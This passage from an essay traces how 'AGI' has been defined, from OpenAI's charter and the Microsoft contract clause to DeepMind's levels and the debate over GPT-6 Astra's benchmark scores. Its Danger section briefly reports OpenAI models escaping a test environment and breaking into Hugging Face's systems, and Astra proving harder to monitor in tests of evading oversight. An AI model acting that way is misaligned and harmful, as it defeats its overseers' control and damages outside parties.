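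Sutskever's timetable was about as bold as Legg's. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years of work with that much computing power. That puts AGI between 2023 and 2025. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. He was asking a donor for money, so his forecasts may have been optimistic. Even so, by January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever were able to convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a very large appetite for investing, whereas Goertzel had found no such appetite in 2010.

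### A definition by paid work

In the charter it published on 9 April 2018, OpenAI stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The letters show that this aim dates back at least to OpenAI's founding, though The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented it as a new mission and concluded that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI". The definition was new, and it contains nothing about transfer, curiosity or causes.

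OpenAI's definition is looser than the launch text in one way, since it requires machines to do "most" work rather than "virtually every" task. It is stricter in requiring them to outperform people rather than equal them, and to work without much supervision. Karnofsky's imagined adviser, which recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out, would not qualify however good its advice. The definition also isn't limited to intellectual work, so it includes physical work such as bricklaying.

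Paid work is easier to measure than cognition. Governments record what people earn in each occupation, and an employer can compare a machine with a clerk on cost and errors without a theory of intelligence. Nilsson's employment test was attractive for this reason, and the charter's definition is close to that test with a threshold added. It is even closer to Gubrud's 1997 definition, which was also based on replacing human intelligence in industrial operations.

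OpenAI did not say whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money they earn. Changing prices would also affect the measurement. If machines take over bookkeeping and make it nearly free, bookkeeping becomes a smaller part of the economy's paid work, so taking it over could lower the machines' score. Anyone applying the test would have to fix a base year, just as Nilsson's test needs a fixed list of jobs.

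The charter's definition leaves out many abilities, such as following a joke, comforting a friend or learning a card game by watching others play, because nobody pays for them or because people use them mostly at home. It also leaves out the ability to learn, except where doing a job well requires it. A machine that met Goertzel and Wang's 2007 definition, which was based on the potential to learn, would not be an AGI under the charter until it had learned to do most paid work.

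Suppose an economy pays for four kinds of work and engineers build two machines, one that drives and handles goods and one that does paperwork.

| Kind of work | Share of all pay | Who does it better |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, warehouses and factories | 30% | Handling machine |
| Paperwork and accounts | 25% | Clerical machine |
| Care, cleaning and repairs | 25% | People |
| Research, design and management | 20% | People |

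The machines outperform people at work that earns 55 per cent of all pay. If "most" means more than half by value, and the machines need little supervision, they are AGI under the charter. Yet neither machine can learn the card game, explain why a character in a novel lied, or design an experiment, so they fall far short of the launch text's "virtually every intellectual task". Joining them under a single control program would leave the same gaps. The result is reversed for a program with every human mental ability but no body. It could take over only the paperwork, research, design and management, which earn 45 per cent of pay, so it would meet the launch text's standard but not the charter's.

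The change also affects who would judge whether a system is AGI. Researchers might claim some authority over whether a machine thinks as broadly as a person, but employers and customers are more natural judges of whether it does a job better. The charter names no judge, although one of its promises needs one. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Like Legg's 2009 plan for funding safe AGI, the promise depends on somebody recognising early enough that AGI is close, and here the judge would be a competitor. Given what OpenAI's founders had written about DeepMind, they would have found it hard to call that company value-aligned.

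OpenAI still varied its wording by audience. Nine days after the charter appeared, its strategy and communications director told a committee of the US Congress in written testimony that the goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits all of humanity (Clark, 2018). The next year, in *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever gave the charter's definition with "automated" in place of "highly autonomous" and traced the mission to the Dartmouth conjecture. The link is loose, since the conjecture concerned every feature of intelligence, whether or not it had economic value.

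### AGI as a contract term

The founders' fear of DeepMind led them to Microsoft. Sutskever had argued that the largest experiments would decide who succeeded, and those needed more money than donors were giving. In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that the nonprofit governed and that capped investors' profits. In August 2018 Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet with a warning that investors would be wise to regard an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Altman wrote that he expected to take no shares, but might want some if it turned out that they were going to build something valuable that was not AGI.

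Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and supplied computing power. OpenAI explained at the time that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean a change of focus, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Voss's experience supports OpenAI's concern that selling a product would be a distraction.

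The contract became public only at the trial in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short item in The Verge, reports that the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the plural "systems". The singular may be only a legal drafting habit, but on a strict reading it would exclude the pair of machines in the table unless they counted as one system.

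Microsoft's deal with OpenAI covered only technology that fell short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Musk's complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, quotes OpenAI's website as stating that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board had the sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, and it could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

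The clause let a nonprofit sell its technology and still promise the final product to humanity. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained something similar from Google in 2014, when an ethics board received control of any core AGI technology. OpenAI's version had more force because AGI would cut off a paying customer, but this also opened the definition to dispute. OpenAI's board would decide whether a system qualified as AGI, and OpenAI would gain if it did. Musk had no confidence that the arrangement would hold. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman replied privately that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best way to get them with the least compromise.

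In December 2024 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a different test for AGI. According to Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, and TechRepublic describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board, so it is unclear whether the threshold replaced the older definition or supplemented it.

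The profit test does not work as a definition of intelligence. A program that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a machine with every human ability might earn little if several competitors sold equally good ones. The test makes more sense as protection for investors. Their profits were capped, and under this test Microsoft could not lose the technology until OpenAI had systems capable of earning the full amount. Accountants can also measure profits, although the reported wording requires only the ability to generate them, which someone would have had to forecast.

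### The expert panel and the end of the clause

OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, required a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) announced the agreement on 28 October 2025 and supported the conversion. As before, only OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Edwards (2025) reported in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion and that both companies gained more freedom to pursue AGI independently.

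The panel removed the worst conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 whether or not AGI came first. Its exclusivity would still end with AGI, as would its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire after 2030 in any case. The panel of scientists would therefore have ruled mainly on exclusivity and a few years' access to research, using a definition of AGI based on economic output. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new partners, the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

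That lasted two months, until 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced terms under which Microsoft keeps a licence to its models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that the panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the terms changed because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft was concerned that this would breach their contract.

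Willison's reading is very probably right, though it is an inference. The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. Its terms cover models, products and payments, but not the research methods for which AGI had been one of two possible end dates. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again. The main change it describes, the loss of exclusivity, was already in the April terms, so it is probably a late account of the same deal.

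## What laboratories call the goal now, and the objections to it

When OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in April 2026, they no longer needed a definition of AGI. By then the other large laboratories had each chosen their own terms for the goal. Google DeepMind had tried to define AGI precisely, Anthropic avoided the term, and Meta had adopted it before switching to "superintelligence".

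### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine earlier definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. They decided that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. It need not have a body either, but it must be able to learn new skills. It also should not have to be in use to count as AGI, because a definition based on the work machines actually do would partly measure legal limits, such as any ban on machines practising medicine.

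Their grid has two columns, one for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The rows rate performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who can write it.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
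| 0. No AI | | Calculator | Crowds of paid human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Like an unskilled person or a little better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

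AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it does this better than any person, so it belongs at the highest level of the narrow column. ChatGPT counts as general because it could attempt almost anything that people do in writing. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues thought it competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They rated it "Emerging AGI" because a system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In their view, Legg's definition and most older ones correspond to Competent AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

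*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreads the grid when it says that Morris and colleagues classed the systems of the time as competent narrow AI and not as AGI of any level. They rated language models competent at a few tasks, but their overall rating was Emerging AGI. If a chatbot from 2023 was already a kind of AGI, a company can truthfully announce AGI whenever it likes, and the public can tell how much it is claiming only from the adjective.

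According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. A more practical problem is that there is no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues admit that their placements of systems on the grid are approximate and that exact ones would require a standard benchmark.

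Google DeepMind returned to this problem in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg and Morris again as co-authors, divided human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning, attention and social cognition. It proposed giving the same unpublished tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, testers would report what percentage of the people the machine outperformed. A machine that did very well in nine faculties but very badly in learning would no longer pass by doing "most" tasks well.

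The proposal improves on the grid, but nobody can yet carry it out in full. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The ability to learn was already a requirement for AGI in the book that Goertzel edited with Pennachin, so one of the oldest criteria was still among the hardest to test.

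### "Powerful AI" and "superintelligence"

In 2011 Dario Amodei thought the Singularity Institute's idea of "friendly" AI was too vague, and he has a similar complaint about AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the Anthropic chief executive called AGI an imprecise term that had picked up a lot of science fiction and hype, and said he preferred "powerful AI". He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Although the name sounds more modest than AGI, the standard is higher, because older definitions of AGI required only the abilities of ordinary people.

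Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Although he used the term "powerful AI", *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists his forecast among predictions of AGI, next to Altman's forecast of superintelligence within "a few thousand days".

Meta adopted the goal late, although Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind in 2013. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, though he told The Verge that he had no short definition of it. In mid-2025 he founded Meta Superintelligence Labs, without claiming that Meta had already reached general intelligence. His open letter that July promised a "personal superintelligence" that each user would direct towards their own aims, which he contrasted with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. He was still promising it to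 billions of people in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026). On Google DeepMind's grid, superintelligence means outperforming every human at a wide range of tasks, and an assistant could be extremely useful to billions of people without coming close to that.

Altman's remarks have been less consistent. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build it. That August, after releasing GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people defined it in too many ways. OpenAI could still have cut off some of Microsoft's rights then by declaring AGI, so its chief executive had some reason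 to be vague about the term.

A few days before OpenAI released its next flagship model in September 2026, the Sources podcast asked him about AGI again. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that he called AGI at best "a very poorly defined term" and said he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term".

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

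That model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagreed with its chief executive about the term almost at once. At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman said people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

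A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's launch materials did not formally make the claim either, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The claim that Astra was AGI therefore rested on the opinion of one senior person with a stake in it.

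The number most people cited in support came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules, the goal and a plan by acting. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores because the foundation ran the model with two harnesses, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what it can remember between moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long sessions so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

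| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how much reasoning it did, but without it, Astra missed more than a third of the possible score even at maximum effort. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient. OpenAI quoted the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark".

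ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no single set of games could establish that. It also thinks a future AGI should manage the games with the Standard harness. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

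The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the sceptics' case in more detail. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement. Nvidia also built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, so if clearing the games made a system AGI, that combination would have to count too.

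Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* misleadingly describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. The Next Web reports that the adapter uses documented features that any developer working with Astra can call, and ARC Prize says its open-source repository covers both harnesses.

The higher score can also reasonably be defended, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would make them start each move with only their written notes. Six months earlier, Burnell and colleagues had recommended that testers evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admitted that a machine's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness. The 99.9 per cent is therefore the better measure of how well the whole system plays, and the 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models.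 Neither score shows whether Astra could do the wide range of tasks that any definition of AGI requires.

The standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming people at most paid work, is more relevant, and the evidence on it is mixed. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one of automating multi-step workflows. These tests don't provide human scores for comparison, but it is hard to say that a system outperforms people at most work when it fails most of the workflows it attempts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than Sol on workplace tasks drawn from 44 occupations.

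Artificial Analysis also gave Astra the same overall score as Sol, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Live Science cited this as evidence against OpenAI's claim. The Next Web adds that Artificial Analysis soon replaced the version of the index that critics had cited with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets.

Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. That may eventually prove true of some of Astra's critics, but in September 2026 they had good grounds for doubt, and the benchmark's designers shared their doubts. By 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

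### Superintelligence as official language

President Trump has since ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Zuckerberg and Musk adopted the new term, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI". The voluntary safety accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

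Legg put the same two words in the title of his 2008 thesis, when using them could still make a researcher look like a crank. If agencies follow the order literally, they will use the words for every program they now call AI, including many that Morris and colleagues would have placed near the bottom of their grid.

By November, in contrast, laboratory leaders were using the word for something they thought was close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still checking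 the proof. Even if it holds, Wang's conclusion depends on treating know-how as separate from intelligence. That distinction does not matter under OpenAI's charter, because a machine that lacks the know-how to do a job does not outperform the person who has it.

A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such an agreement would need a scale that distinguishes between superhuman machines. Google DeepMind's grid doesn't distinguish between them, since its top level covers everything that outperforms all humans.

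### Too vague to guide research

Two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, people still had no agreed way to tell whether it was AGI, a problem critics had warned of. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues argue in their position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the shared term hides disagreement about its meaning, so researchers who want quite different things believe they have a common goal and never debate what it should be.

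They also argue that a vague goal makes research worse, because after an experiment a researcher can present almost any improvement as a step towards AGI. They list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to whether it has processed similar data before, and complain that most papers relying on the word never define it. They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and consult more disciplines and affected communities when choosing them.

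Defenders of the goal can answer that better definitions are available. Besides Google DeepMind's proposals, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a quantitative definition in 2025 that compares a machine with a well-educated adult across the abilities in a standard psychological theory of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such improvements. But they think the term "AGI" has acquired a cultural significance that no careful definition will remove, and that a single unifying goal makes it harder to pursue many different ones.

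The better reply is that researchers can do precise work toward a distant, vague goal. DeepMind's founders wanted AGI, but the Atari scores their team published were precise enough for anyone to dispute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves point out that privacy and fairness are contested ideas, and researchers study both without first settling what they mean. Vagueness does much more harm when someone announces that the goal has been reached, as Brockman did.

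In arguing for pluralism, they cite the decades when the field neglected neural networks as an example of what happens when everyone follows the same fashion. But around 2010 AGI was itself a neglected minority goal, and a funder who followed their advice would have had good reason to give Goertzel or Legg some money. Their complaint is about the goal's present dominance. Companies now have far more computing power than universities, so the goals of a few companies can become the field's.

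### Contested values

Any list of the abilities that make up general intelligence reflects an opinion about which abilities matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of a definition that seems purely technical but reflects such an opinion. The formula gives most weight to environments that a short program can describe, so its creators in effect decided that comforting a frightened child counts for almost nothing. OpenAI's charter instead counts work that people pay for. A laboratory that adopts either definition is choosing for everyone its machines will affect, and most of those people never learn about the choice.

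This is true, but it applies to most worthwhile goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health and well-being, which also carry assumptions about what is desirable. Doctors disagree about what counts as healthy but still do useful medical research. The sensible response is to state the values openly, as Morris and colleagues partly did when they asked for tasks that people value for social and artistic as well as economic reasons. Burnell and colleagues were also open about leaving adults without a secondary education out of their human sample, a debatable choice that excludes a large part of the world's population.

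Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". People disagree about what that requires at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. The researchers answer that democratic deliberation could settle the question, but then it could also settle which abilities an AGI should have.

### A promise that raises money

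Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's vagueness helps the people selling it. Ordinary technological hype ends when a product disappoints its buyers. He calls AGI "deep hype" because it promises to transform civilisation but has no deadline or agreed test, which makes it nearly impossible to show that the promise has failed. Each investor can imagine the version they like. Warnings of catastrophe also help, by making the technology seem powerful and its makers seem responsible. He cites OpenAI's 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, which valued the company at $300 billion although nobody could say exactly what AGI was or how it would make money.

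The events of September 2026 fit his account fairly well. OpenAI's chief executive came close to calling AGI an irrelevant marketing term, and within days its president used the term to market a model. Missed dates do not seem to deter investors either. Sutskever's 2017 timetable for AGI ended in 2025, the year of that funding round.

The early companies are a difficulty for Belsunces Gonçalves's argument, however. Goertzel made much the same promise for years and could not raise $25 million, and DeepMind fell far short of its target as late as 2013. If the promise alone attracted money, it should have done so then. Investors became generous after neural networks began to win contests, and OpenAI's 2025 investors had seen ChatGPT. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that the promise borrows credibility from visible progress, but he then describes AGI as the product of financial and political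 agendas more than of science. That understates how much the promise's credibility depends on the progress.

He also wrongly credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining the term, and he places an open letter from March 2023 after a Senate hearing held that May. More seriously, he presents AGI as technically infeasible even though he cites researchers on both sides of the question. A promise that helps a company raise money may still be true. His argument is a good reason to distrust what companies say about AGI, especially when they are raising money, but a weak reason to think nobody should try to build it.

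### Danger

The objection that the Singularity Institute raised in 2010 now comes from people who run the laboratories. Alexandr Wang of Meta argues that AI research is much less difficult than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI systems that manage the proof could soon take over the research and improve themselves without human help. Progress in medicine, weapons and the economy would then become too fast for anyone to understand or supervise. He thinks a system a thousand times smarter than a person would be nearly impossible to control (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Other experts expect superintelligent AI as soon as 2027 because AI is already speeding up research (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026). This is essentially the intelligence explosion that most of AAAI's 2009 panel doubted.

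There is also direct evidence of poor control. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Fried reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. According to Live Science, OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, over safety concerns. None of these problems depended on whether the models were AGI. This slightly weakens the case against AGI as a goal in particular, because a company could renounce the term and still build the same autonomous agents.

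Laboratories usually reply that somebody will build such machines anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015, and the result was another competitor. The argument is strongest when developers cannot reach an agreement, but it also discourages them from trying. Wang rejects part of it, although his own company is racing to build superintelligence. He called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and consider only how to make it safe.

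A second reply is that giving up the goal would also give up its benefits. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can provide some of these, but it learned from a large stock of laboratory data that many scientific problems lack. A general system might help with those problems. How much this matters depends on how large one thinks the danger is, and estimates vary widely. Even the blogger Zvi, who is more worried than most, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

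Altman and Brockman's proposal accepts much of the objection by asking developers to stop at each step until safeguards are in place. It is the most promising of these replies, provided rivals join and someone can check whether they comply. A company that called for limits only on its competitors, or only after it had taken the lead, would deserve less credit.

### Two AAAI panels

In March 2025 AAAI published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the report of another presidential panel, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. The report covered 17 topics, from factual accuracy to the politics of AI, with a separate chapter on AGI. The panel also surveyed the field, which the 2009 panel had not done. Of the 475 people who answered, about two-thirds worked in universities and just over half were in North America.

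The most widely repeated result is that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, so a respondent could expect AGI within ten years and still give that answer if they thought a new idea was needed first. Their opinion of scaling is also dated, because they answered well before the models of 2026 existed.

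Given a choice, 77 per cent of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23 per cent chose AGI. Many AGI researchers would reject the choice, since they claim to be doing both. If private companies did develop AGI, 82 per cent wanted it to be publicly owned. Most respondents, then, did not share the laboratories' priorities, but 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully. The survey also found that 79 per cent thought the general perception of AI's abilities did not match reality, which gives Belsunces Gonçalves's argument about hype some support from within the field.

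The members of the 2009 panel discussed among themselves AI's long-term prospects and the public's fears, but did not judge whether human-level AI was a sound goal. By 2025 the subject had become respectable enough for the society to write about AGI by name in an official publication and ask its community who should own it.

The two reports cannot show how far opinion among researchers moved, because the 2009 panel did not survey the field and the two panels considered different questions. The field had also changed, since many of the 2025 respondents would have been students or in other work in 2009. Those respondents were also self-selected. A survey in 2009 might have found just as many researchers willing to let AGI research continue, since most of them seem to have considered it harmless.
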